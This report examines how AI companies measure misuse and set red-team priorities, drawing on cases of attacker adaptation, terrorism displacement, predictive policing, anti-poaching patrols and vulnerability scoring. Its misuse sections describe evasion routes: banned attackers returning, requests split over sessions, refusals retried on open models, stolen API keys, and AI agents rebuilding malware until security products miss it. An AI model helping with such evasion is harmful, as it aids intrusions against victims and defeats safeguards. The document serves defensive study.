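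Grouping does not give a detection probability, because an analyst who sees no suspicious groups cannot tell whether misuse is absent or well hidden. But the groups can make a random audit more efficient. Reviewers could sample a few hundred conversations from every large group, including the unremarkable ones, and compare the misuse they find with what the classifiers flagged there. A good place for the red team to start would be a group where reviewers found several cases but the classifiers flagged none.

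## Attackers who adapt or move elsewhere

Attackers react when a company catches them, so a company that measured its detection rates accurately in January could be badly wrong about them by July. If it blocks one method of misuse, the people who relied on that method may start using another. Accident records go out of date more slowly, because replacing a bolt that keeps cracking does not make the other parts more likely to fail.

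An attacker who loses an account can open a new one, change their method, spread the work over several models, or move to a model or account that the company cannot link to them. Each response changes the company's records differently.

### New accounts and new methods

An attacker's simplest response to a ban is to come back. OpenAI reported in October 2025 on a "recidivist" influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. If a company doesn't recognise a returning attacker, it will count the same attacker twice.

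Some attackers prepare for bans. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and follows the instructions it gets back. Its operators can replace its Gemini access key remotely, without reinstalling the program. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the developers expected defenders to block parts of their system and designed the program to keep working if they did.

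Other attackers change what they do. One scam network that OpenAI shut down removed the em dashes from its messages, in some cases by asking ChatGPT to do it. People online had been discussing em dashes for months as a sign of AI writing, and the scammers apparently learned from that discussion, so an attacker can find out what might give them away without losing an account. Anyone counting AI-written scams by their em dashes would have seen the count fall, even though the scammers had only changed their punctuation.

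In September 2026, Anthropic described a much faster kind of adaptation by the Russian espionage group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. Anthropic calls this group GTG-20006 and links it to one that other investigators call Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

Spies have traditionally used a hacking tool until defenders learned to recognise it, then spent time and money on a replacement. GTG-20006 gave this job to AI agents, which checked whether security products were detecting the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operators mainly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can write them.

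The agents were evading security software on victims' computers, and Anthropic still caught the group, so the case is not evidence that attackers can use automation to evade an AI company's monitoring. But it does show how quickly some records go out of date. A digital fingerprint of the malware becomes useless after one rebuild. The behaviour remains recognisable because the group still has to ask a model to keep changing a program until security products miss it, and a red team can test whether a model will comply with such a request.

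The same problem affects investigators who identify groups by their tools. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to threat analysts, hackers increasingly build new software for each attack. Two attacks by the same group may then look like the work of different groups.

### Several models, open models and stolen access

The Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT used it to write instructions for generating videos, apparently with other companies' models. OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware. The users had researched how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they automated that work or which model they used.

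OpenAI's records of such a project may contain the planning but not the result. An investigator who judged the project only by what ChatGPT produced could easily underestimate the harm. Attackers may split their work to avoid detection, or because, like other users, they choose the model that is best at each task.

An attacker can avoid monitoring altogether by running an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download. This used to mean accepting a much weaker model. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which were one or two months older. Kimi 2.5 was not as good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

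The safeguards on these models are also weaker. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that attackers using older open models could often get past a refusal by starting a new session and trying again. Repeated attempts on a company's service can draw attention to the account, but an attacker who runs the model on their own computer loses only a little time.

Attackers can also keep using a commercial model through someone else's account. In several break-ins, criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole the victims' access keys for AI services. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

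By November 2026, both routes were common enough to worry the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on November 24, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, which let AI agents carry out an attack and were originally built for red teaming. The officials said attackers were combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to AI services.

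The NCSC did not think AI had given these attackers new abilities. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

If attackers run an open model themselves, an AI company will have no record of what they do with it. If they buy resold access to the company's own model, their conversations will pass through its systems, but under the name of a reseller or customer. The company could still find the attackers by looking at behaviour instead of the account holder. Google suggests that providers also look for network traces of the software that pools many accounts.

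### How to read a fall in detections

Suppose a company caught 200 attackers last year and 100 this year. It might conclude that its safeguards had put people off. But attackers may also have become harder to catch or gone elsewhere. The following invented figures produce the same fall in three ways:

| | Attackers on the service | Attackers who moved elsewhere | Detection probability | Detections |
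|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000 | 0 | 20% | 200 |
| This year, if half gave up (deterrence) | 500 | 0 | 20% | 100 |
| This year, if they got better at hiding (evasion) | 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| This year, if half moved (departure) | 500 | 500 | 20% | 100 |

Only deterrence reduces the total number of attackers. In the other two cases there are still 1,000, and the company's count of detections cannot show which case it is in. The company first needs to check whether its own investigators simply did less work. It can then compare its records with other evidence:

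| Evidence | Deterrence | Evasion | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted test accounts that the company catches | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |
| Detections at other AI companies | Unchanged or lower | Unchanged | Higher, unless attackers chose open-weight models |
| AI-assisted attacks that victims and investigators find | Fewer | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The planted accounts have to use attackers' current methods. If the testers reuse last year's methods, the company may catch as many accounts as before and wrongly rule out evasion. All three explanations may be partly true, since beginners might give up while experienced criminals find a new method and spies move to an open model.

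The evidence from victims is often incomplete. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) notes that the data from many incidents doesn't show AI assistance. Sophos could examine AI's role in one case because the attacker's development framework was still on a device the company could access. It thinks there are probably more AI-assisted attacks than any security company can prove. Investigators should therefore also track the total number of attacks, although that can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

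Martin (2026) reported on September 22, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that cyberattacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. If an AI company's detections of hacking fell over those two months, this outside evidence would make it hard to argue that attackers in general were giving up.

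The statement would be weaker evidence that the company's own attackers had left. It mentions open models and resellers, which is consistent with their having left, but many of the people behind the new attacks may never have used a monitored account. To find out, the company would need to match individual attackers, as OpenAI did with the influence operation that Anthropic had exposed.

A brief drop in detected misuse can also be misleading. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, describes how terrorists may respond to a military raid by carrying out planned attacks early. They then need time to replace what they used, and the news media may mistake this lull for a sign that the raid worked. After a large round of bans, a few quiet weeks could similarly mean that attackers are setting up new accounts. The company should wait several months before treating the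 drop as lasting.

### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Hijackings are one of the best-measured examples of displacement. Before 1973, there were more than 16 a quarter worldwide. In January 1973, American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and airports in other countries soon did the same. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years.

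*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined hijackings and other types of terrorist attack that involved more than one country, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. In its statistical model, the number of attacks of each type depends on recent numbers of all the types. This let Enders and Sandler estimate how a new policy changed the number of attacks of the type it targeted and of the other types.

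Sandler gives their estimates of the change per quarter after airports installed the detectors:

| Type of attack | Change per quarter |
|---|---|
| Hijackings of planes | 14 fewer |
| Other hostage-taking, such as kidnappings | Almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

The increases add up to about 19, more than the fall in hijackings. Enders and Sandler also found a fall in diplomatic incidents, so this does not prove that metal detectors caused more terrorism overall. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime prevention research, summarises a later analysis that combined five studies. In that analysis, airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period. The change in the total was not statistically significant.

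Four of the five studies behind the combined result used data from 1968 to 1988, so they probably analysed many of the same events and aren't fully independent. The result also doesn't rule out a moderate rise or fall in the total number of attacks, and counting attacks ignores differences in how much harm each one causes. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, so the harm could have grown even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

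Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. But assassinations of diplomats and military staff outside the protected buildings increased.

An analyst who counted only hijackings would have missed all of this, and an AI company that counts only misuse of its own model has the same problem. The terrorists' aims help to explain where they went, since hijackings and kidnappings can both produce ransom money, prisoner releases and publicity. To guess where an attacker will go next, a company should therefore start with what the attacker wanted from the model.

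Hijackers also found ways around the detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a new series of hijackings between 1978 and 1981 in which attackers used plastic guns and bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. Many of the later hijackers were seeking asylum in Cuba, so at least some were probably newcomers exploiting a weakness that others had found. Sandler points out that news coverage helps such methods spread.

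### Many attackers do not move

Displacement is often much smaller than this for ordinary crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of their observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover. When crime moved to another area, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

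Crackdowns on online markets can also reduce crime for a while. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. In December 2018, the FBI coordinated an operation that closed a number of these sites and included arrests. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks, so many customers did not immediately switch to another seller. Closing a single site had a shorter effect.

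Terrorist groups and state spies like GTG-20006 are unusually determined attackers. Someone who asks a chatbot out of curiosity to write a scam message may give up after a refusal. A company should expect some attackers to stop, some to adapt and some to leave, in proportions that depend on how much they want the result and how hard it is to get elsewhere.

The attackers who stay are therefore likely to be more determined, on average, than the original group. If a safeguard deters 800 of 1,000 casual attackers but only 10 of 100 professional ones, the professionals' share rises from 9% to 31% (90 of 290). The company's records might then show a rise in average sophistication, even though there are fewer professionals than before.

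### Testing the next-cheapest route

Once a company has blocked a method, the red team should test what attackers are likely to try instead. Suppose an attacker wants a set of fake login pages and has four ways to get it:

| Route | Attacker's time |
|---|---|
| Ask the company's model directly | 1 hour |
| Split the request over several sessions | 3 hours |
| Use another company's model | 5 hours |
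| Run an open-weight model | 8 hours |

If the company blocks direct requests, the attacker needs 3 hours instead of 1. If it also stops people from splitting the request, the attacker needs 5 hours. The company cannot raise the time above 5 hours on its own, because the attacker will then use another company's model. A red team that only kept rewording the direct request would miss the route attackers were now most likely to take.

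The team should also try the task on the best open-weight model. If that model does it well, the company's safeguards will do little to stop a determined attacker, although they may still deter casual ones and give investigators a chance to catch the rest. If the open model fails, attackers have fewer alternatives and the company's safeguards matter more. In the evaluation of Kimi 2.5, finding and exploiting software flaws was closer to the tasks that open models fail, which is a reason to test that ability thoroughly even if few attackers appear in the records. The team should repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open model comes out.

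Each priority should also have an expiry date, when the team stops working on it unless there is a good reason to continue, such as a recent case or a test in which the old method still worked. Hijackings took about five years to pick up again after airports installed metal detectors. AI agents can rebuild a piece of malware far faster, so a priority based on one tool or trick might need a review every three months.

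A priority based on an attacker's aim can last longer than one based on a tool. The NCSC named Artex as the framework getting the most attention in November 2026 and listed five others, but warned that "different tools come and go". OpenAI has repeatedly found attackers adding AI to their existing ways of working. A test of whether a model will help to steal passwords is therefore likely to stay relevant after Artex disappears. An annual review might be enough, but the team should review the priority sooner if the company releases a new model or somebody publishes a way around its safeguards.

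The expiry date applies only to the team's time, and the safeguard stays in place. If an airport removed its metal detectors because nobody had brought a gun for a year, people could start bringing guns again. For the same reason, a company can keep an old attack as an automated test, which costs very little to run on each new model.

A priority can also become outdated because attackers get harder to detect. Like Google, the NCSC considers current attack tools easy to detect, but it warned that future ones might be stealthier. A red team can prepare by repeating a simulated attack more slowly and with fewer actions, to find the point at which the company stops noticing it.

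## Police and ranger patrols guided by past finds

Even if attackers never adapt, a red team that tests mostly where it has found misuse will keep finding misuse there and learn little about anything else. Police forces and park rangers can create the same feedback loop when they patrol where earlier patrols found crimes or poachers' traps. Researchers in both fields have worked out how the loop distorts records and how to correct for it.

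### Drug arrests in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used it for drug crime.

Police records contain only the crimes that police know about, so Lum and Isaac estimated drug use separately by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

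They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor, for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people for extra policing at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they added these crimes to the record, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

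The survey baseline is imperfect because it applies national data to one city and assumes that people use drugs near their homes. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. Errors in the baseline could change the size of the gap but are unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference. AI companies have no comparable survey of misuse, so they would find it harder to notice such a gap.

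### An urn that learns the wrong crime rate

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple model to show why the loop occurs. Imagine an urn with red balls for a city's northern district and black balls for its southern one. Each day, a police officer does the following:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour.
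2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, they add another ball of the same colour.

The balls represent the crime record. Each find makes the officer more likely to return to the same district, while crimes in the other district go unrecorded that day.

Two districts with equal crime rates should get equal numbers of patrols, but the urn does not reliably settle on an equal split. Its long-run share of red balls is random and depends on the starting balls. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the north will usually end up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols, so a biased starting record tends to persist.

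If the crime rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, but the shift can be very slow. If the urn starts with 10 balls of each colour and finds arrive at their average rates, it takes about 1,400 finds for the higher-crime district to get 60% of the patrols, or roughly 37 years at one patrol a day. When two districts are this similar, the starting record and early luck matter more in practice than the difference in crime rates.

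A larger difference takes effect much faster. In this invented example, police make 100 patrols a month and divide them according to all the crimes recorded so far. A patrol has a 20% chance of finding a crime in the north and a 10% chance in the south, so the north should get two-thirds of the patrols. Each district starts with 10 recorded crimes.

| Month | Patrols in the north | Patrols in the south | Average finds in the north | Average finds in the south |
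|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 57 | 43 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 62 | 38 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 65 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 68 | 32 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 79 | 21 | 15.7 | 2.1 |

The north's share passes the correct level in month 5 and keeps rising. The north has more finds partly because it has more crime and partly because it gets more patrols, but every find is counted as evidence of more crime.

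### Discounting finds from busy districts

Ensign and colleagues' correction removes the effect of extra patrols by randomly dropping finds from the record. If 90% of patrols go to the north and 10% to the south, it drops 90% of the finds in the north and 10% of those in the south. Suppose both districts have a 20% crime rate. Out of 100 patrols, the 90 in the north produce 18 finds on average and the 10 in the south produce 2. After the correction, each district has an average of 1.8 finds on record, which reflects their equal crime rates.

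Police can also keep every find and divide each district's total by its share of patrols, which gives 20 for the north (18 ÷ 0.9) and 20 for the south (2 ÷ 0.1). Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In the table's example, police who used only corrected finds would send 67 patrols to the north from month 2 onwards, apart from random variation.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on the Oakland data. One district had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had 7, although survey-based estimates put 61% of the two districts' drug use in the first. Without the correction, the simulated police ended up going only to the first district. With it, the share of patrols sent there settled close to 61%.

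The correction cannot help with a district that police never visit, because there are no finds to adjust. It is also unreliable for a district with very few patrols. If a district gets 1% of all patrols, a single lucky find there counts as 100 finds.

### What victims' reports change

Defenders of predictive policing say the Oakland study did not test how police use the software. The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018) points out that PredPol did not use arrests or predict drug crimes, and that Oakland did not use PredPol. These systems mostly rely on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and car theft. A victim can report a burglary whether or not police were patrolling nearby, so the record depends much less on where police go.

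Victims' reports weaken the loop, but Ensign and colleagues found that they don't remove it if police also add their own finds. In the example above, suppose police give equal weight to their own finds and to residents' reports, and the reports accurately reflect crime rates. The model's formula then gives the north 73% of patrols in the long run, which is much better than 100% but more than the correct 67%.

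Victims report crime more often in some districts than in others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 people. In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime within half a year, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of victims had told the police. A model trained on reported crime predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it predicted 126.1% of the true number.

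Akpinar and colleagues then divided the predictions by each district's reporting rate. This brought the number of predicted hot spots in most districts closer to the true number, but the predictions were still often in the wrong places within a district. Similarly, an AI company that corrected its fraud count using an average detection rate across all fraud could get the total right and still not know which methods it was missing.

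The defenders' best evidence comes from a trial in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013. Each day, police received a map of likely crime locations made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between the two. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but those areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

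This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. It does not show that either method was unbiased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. Semsar, Waters and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore for *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) and found a similar feedback loop in traditional hot-spot policing, which relies on simpler maps of past crime. PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate over the 300 simulated days, but its bias grew faster. A red team therefore cannot escape the loop just by having people, rather than a formula, choose tests from the misuse records.

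Defenders also argue that patrols deter crime, so police may find less of it where they go more often. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American city where the target areas moved because PredPol changed which crimes it used for its forecasts. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. The study also found weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased. The feedback loop can therefore lower or raise the recorded count of an offence, depending on whether patrols mainly prevent the offence or mainly discover it.

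### Snares that rangers miss

Poachers catch animals with wire snares, which are hard to see in a forest. If rangers find a snare, they know somebody has been poaching there, but if they find nothing, the area may be free of snares or they may have missed some.

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses patrol records to predict where rangers will find signs of poaching. It divides a park into one-kilometre squares and measures patrol effort by how far rangers travel in each. If rangers find nothing in a square, that is stronger evidence that there is no poaching there when they have travelled ten kilometres in it than when they have travelled one.

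Suppose a square has a 40% chance of containing snares, and a patrol finds them 30% of the time if they are there. After one patrol finds nothing, the chance that the square contains snares falls only to 32%. After five independent patrols find nothing, it falls to 10%. A model that treats both results as "no poaching" ignores this difference.

PAWS researchers have accounted for snares that rangers miss in several ways. An early model, CAPTURE, had one layer for where poachers set snares and another for whether rangers found them. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that trains several models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions. Each model keeps all the finds but ignores empty searches below a certain level of effort. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) returns to modelling detection explicitly, for each visit.

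PAWS predicts the chance that rangers will find poaching at a given level of effort:

chance of a find = chance of poaching × chance of finding it with that much effort

If the prediction stays near zero however far rangers patrol, there is probably little poaching in the square. If it rises steeply with the distance they patrol, there may be snares that short patrols would miss.

### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

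Testing PAWS only on old patrol records would reward it for predicting where rangers used to look. Xu and colleagues therefore arranged field tests in rarely patrolled areas of Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They sorted the areas by predicted risk but did not tell the rangers how each area was rated.

The table shows how many of the patrolled squares had signs of poaching:

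| Field test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | None |

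The high-risk squares had the most finds in all four tests, but patrol effort makes the Ugandan results harder to interpret. In the first test, rangers covered about 4 kilometres in each high-risk square and 1.3 in each low-risk one, even though they did not know the ratings. Per 100 kilometres patrolled, they made finds in about 8 high-risk squares and 16 low-risk squares. This comparison slightly understates the high-risk results, because a square counts only once however many snares it contains. Still, the extra effort could explain much of why the high-risk squares had more finds in that test.

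The Cambodian results are more convincing because patrol effort was similar across the three risk groups. In the first test there, rangers made finds in about 13 squares per 100 kilometres patrolled in high-risk areas, 4 in medium-risk areas and none in low-risk areas. The model's predictions were therefore useful in places with little patrol history.

Rangers in Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in an average month. This is weaker evidence for PAWS because there was no control group, and the park had more than doubled its number of rangers since 2016.

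### Known hot spots and little-visited areas

Better predictions do not guarantee that rangers will explore little-known areas. Xu and colleagues designed PAWS's patrol planner to avoid places where predictions are uncertain, because rangers want to be confident of finding snares. At its most cautious setting, the planner multiplies the predicted chance of a find by (1 − uncertainty). A little-known square with a 30% chance and an uncertainty of 0.8 scores 0.06, while a familiar square with a 15% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.135, so the rangers would go to the familiar square and the other would remain little known.

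Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2020), in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, took the opposite approach and gave uncertain places a bonus. They treated patrol planning as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler can exploit the machine that has paid best so far or explore another that might be better. A standard solution gives each option a score:

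score = average find rate + √(3 ln *t* ÷ 2*n*)

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times rangers have tried that option. Suppose that after 100 rounds, rangers have found snares on 60% of 50 visits to a hot spot and 20% of 5 visits to another square. The hot spot scores 0.97 and the other square 1.38, so they visit the other square next. If its average stays at 20%, the hot spot will have the higher score after about seven more visits there.

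This method can waste a lot of time in a large park, so Xu and colleagues developed a version called LIZARD that learns from similar places. If rangers find little in one riverside forest, LIZARD lowers its estimate of what they could find in others like it. Old patrol records can cause another problem. If rangers had already visited a good hot spot thousands of times, the standard formula would give it almost no bonus and could send them to a worthless new area repeatedly. To avoid this, LIZARD uses the old find rates but ignores the number of old visits when it calculates the bonus.

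In simulations based on Srepok's records, Xu and colleagues scored a plan based only on past finds as 0 and the best possible plan as 100. With one team and 25 squares, LIZARD scored 79.5 after 200 rounds and 93.1 after 500 rounds (about a year and a half of patrols). With ten teams and 100 squares, it scored 71.9 after 500 rounds. The researchers built the simulated park from rangers' recorded finds, so these scores do not show how well LIZARD would detect poaching that rangers had always missed.

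Xu and colleagues had first considered patrols purely to gather information. Conservation experts objected that rangers could not spare the time while poachers were killing animals. A red team may hear the same objection before a product launch if it keeps an exploration reserve, which is testing effort set aside for harms and methods that the records do not point to, because this testing will often produce fewer finds at first.

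### Patrol records and red-team records

Each part of a patrol has a rough equivalent in red teaming:

| Patrols | Red teaming |
|---|---|
| A district or square | A combination of harm and method, such as malware requested in small pieces |
| A snare or a crime | A misuse case |
| Patrol effort | Classifier coverage and test time |
| The chance that a ranger finds a snare | Detection probability |
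| A victim's report | A report of misuse from outside the company |

A company can start by recording where it searched as well as what it found. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) uses more than 230,000 GPS points to reconstruct where rangers went in two Ugandan parks, including on patrols that found nothing. A red team should likewise record its unsuccessful tests and how long they took. If it finds 18 weaknesses in 90 hours of malware testing and 2 in 10 hours of fraud testing, both kinds of testing are finding one weakness every five hours, although the raw counts would make malware look nine times as promising.

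For misuse cases, the company should log which classifiers were running and how well they worked, including changes like those Anthropic made after its study of banned accounts. It should also keep a separate record of cases that outsiders report, because these depend less on what its own classifiers cover.

Unlike rangers, who can only find snares that poachers have already set, a red team creates its own attacks. It can test whether a model will run an entire intrusion without human help, even if nobody has ever been caught trying this. The team can therefore find weaknesses that don't appear in the misuse record, provided that somebody thinks to test for them.

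However, a successful test shows only that the model would help, not that anyone has asked it to. If the team adds its own successes to the misuse record, it could restart the urn's loop, with more testing producing more apparent misuse. The team should keep the two records separate, using the misuse record to estimate what attackers do and the test results to find what they could do.

A park can also be mapped completely, so LIZARD could give a bonus to any of the 4,613 squares in Murchison Falls that rangers had never visited. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to misuse a language model, and no formula can direct a red team to a method missing from its list. The team has to keep adding to the list, for example by asking specialists which harms would be worst or by looking through groups of ordinary conversations for uses that nobody expected.

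## Ranking software flaws by observed exploitation

Network defenders have a shared list of known weaknesses, which AI red teams lack. The list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives a number to each publicly known software flaw, and by mid-2026 it contained more than 318,000. Defenders have also spent years ranking these flaws by what attackers exploit, then checking the rankings against later attacks.

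Companies need to rank software flaws because they cannot fix them all. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies that found the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. A company has to test each patch with its other software, and some fixes need manual work. Most flaws also never seem to attract an attacker. Between July 2016 and December 2022, security sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%.

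The traditional ranking uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how an attacker could use the flaw and what damage they could do, but not how likely anyone is to try.

### A catalogue and a forecast

In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *BOD 22-01* required federal agencies to fix every flaw in the catalogue by a deadline, usually within two weeks. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a patch or workaround. According to SC Magazine, the evidence comes from researchers, software makers, partners and paid threat intelligence services, some of which run honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers). In December 2024, KEV contained 1,228 flaws, about 0.5% of the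 CVE list.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) covers nearly all published flaws. Each day it estimates the probability that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international forum of security teams, publishes the scores for free. Version 3 used 1,477 variables, including the flaw's age, the software's maker and whether working attack code was public. It was trained on 6.4 million observations from the worldwide sensor networks of Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise. F5 Labs later joined as a data partner, and version 4 added detections of malware and of attacks on individual computers.

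### Attacks the sensors miss

Most of the sensors behind version 3 recognised attacks by their signatures, which are patterns written in advance. They mainly monitored internet-facing systems, so they were poorly placed to detect attacks on cars, medical devices or industrial equipment. Jacobs and colleagues think the data are plausibly representative of mass exploitation, but an attacker who targets a few chosen victims, such as a spy, may never touch a sensor. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of known exploited flaws never appeared in more than one in 5,000 organisations.

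KEV can include flaws used in some of these targeted attacks, because a victim or investigator can report the attacks to CISA. But it omits flaws that have no fix or that matter little to the US government or critical infrastructure. Both tools also omit secret flaws that have no CVE number.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence. SecurityWeek found no public reports of exploitation for some KEV entries, although CISA said attackers had exploited all of them. FIRST does not share the data, model or code behind EPSS, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out.

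### Coverage and efficiency

EPSS's developers judge a ranking by two measures:

coverage = exploited flaws that defenders prioritised ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that defenders prioritised ÷ all flaws they prioritised

Suppose a company prioritises 100 flaws and attackers exploit 60 of them, along with 90 others. Efficiency is 60% (60 of 100) and coverage is 40% (60 of 150). The company could get 100% coverage by fixing every flaw, but it would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody attacks.

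The table compares several ways of choosing flaws. The 2022 figures come from Jacobs and colleagues, who used exploitation detected in December of that year. The 2025 figures come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*.

| Flaws prioritised | Date | Share of flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or higher | December 2022 | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS v3 scores | December 2022 | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
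| Everything in KEV | December 2022 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Everything in Metasploit | December 2022 | About 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| CVSS 7 or higher | March 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Highest EPSS v4 scores | March 2025 | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

Ranking flaws by severity, as CVSS does, performs poorly on these measures. Sensors detected attacks on almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, about 4% of the total, so fixing flaws at random would have had an efficiency of about 4%. For the same amount of work, EPSS covered nearly three times as many exploited flaws as CVSS.

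KEV's coverage was low partly because the list is small. Even if attackers had exploited every flaw in it that month, it would have covered only about 12% of the total. KEV also did worse on both measures than Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made attacks. This suggests that knowing which flaws are easy to exploit may predict attackers' next moves better than a short list of flaws they have already exploited. However, the test may have favoured Metasploit, because mass attackers are the most likely both to use ready-made tools and to set off sensors.

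### When an undetected attack counts as no attack

Both measures count a flaw as exploited only if an attack on it was detected. Suppose defenders prioritise 10,000 flaws, and sensors detect attacks on 1,000 flaws, of which 900 were priorities. Measured coverage is 90% (900 of 1,000) and measured efficiency is 9% (900 of 10,000). If attackers also exploited 500 other flaws undetected, and only 100 of these were priorities, true coverage is 67% (1,000 of 1,500) and true efficiency is 10% (1,000 of 10,000). Missed attacks can make coverage look much too high, but they can only make efficiency look too low.

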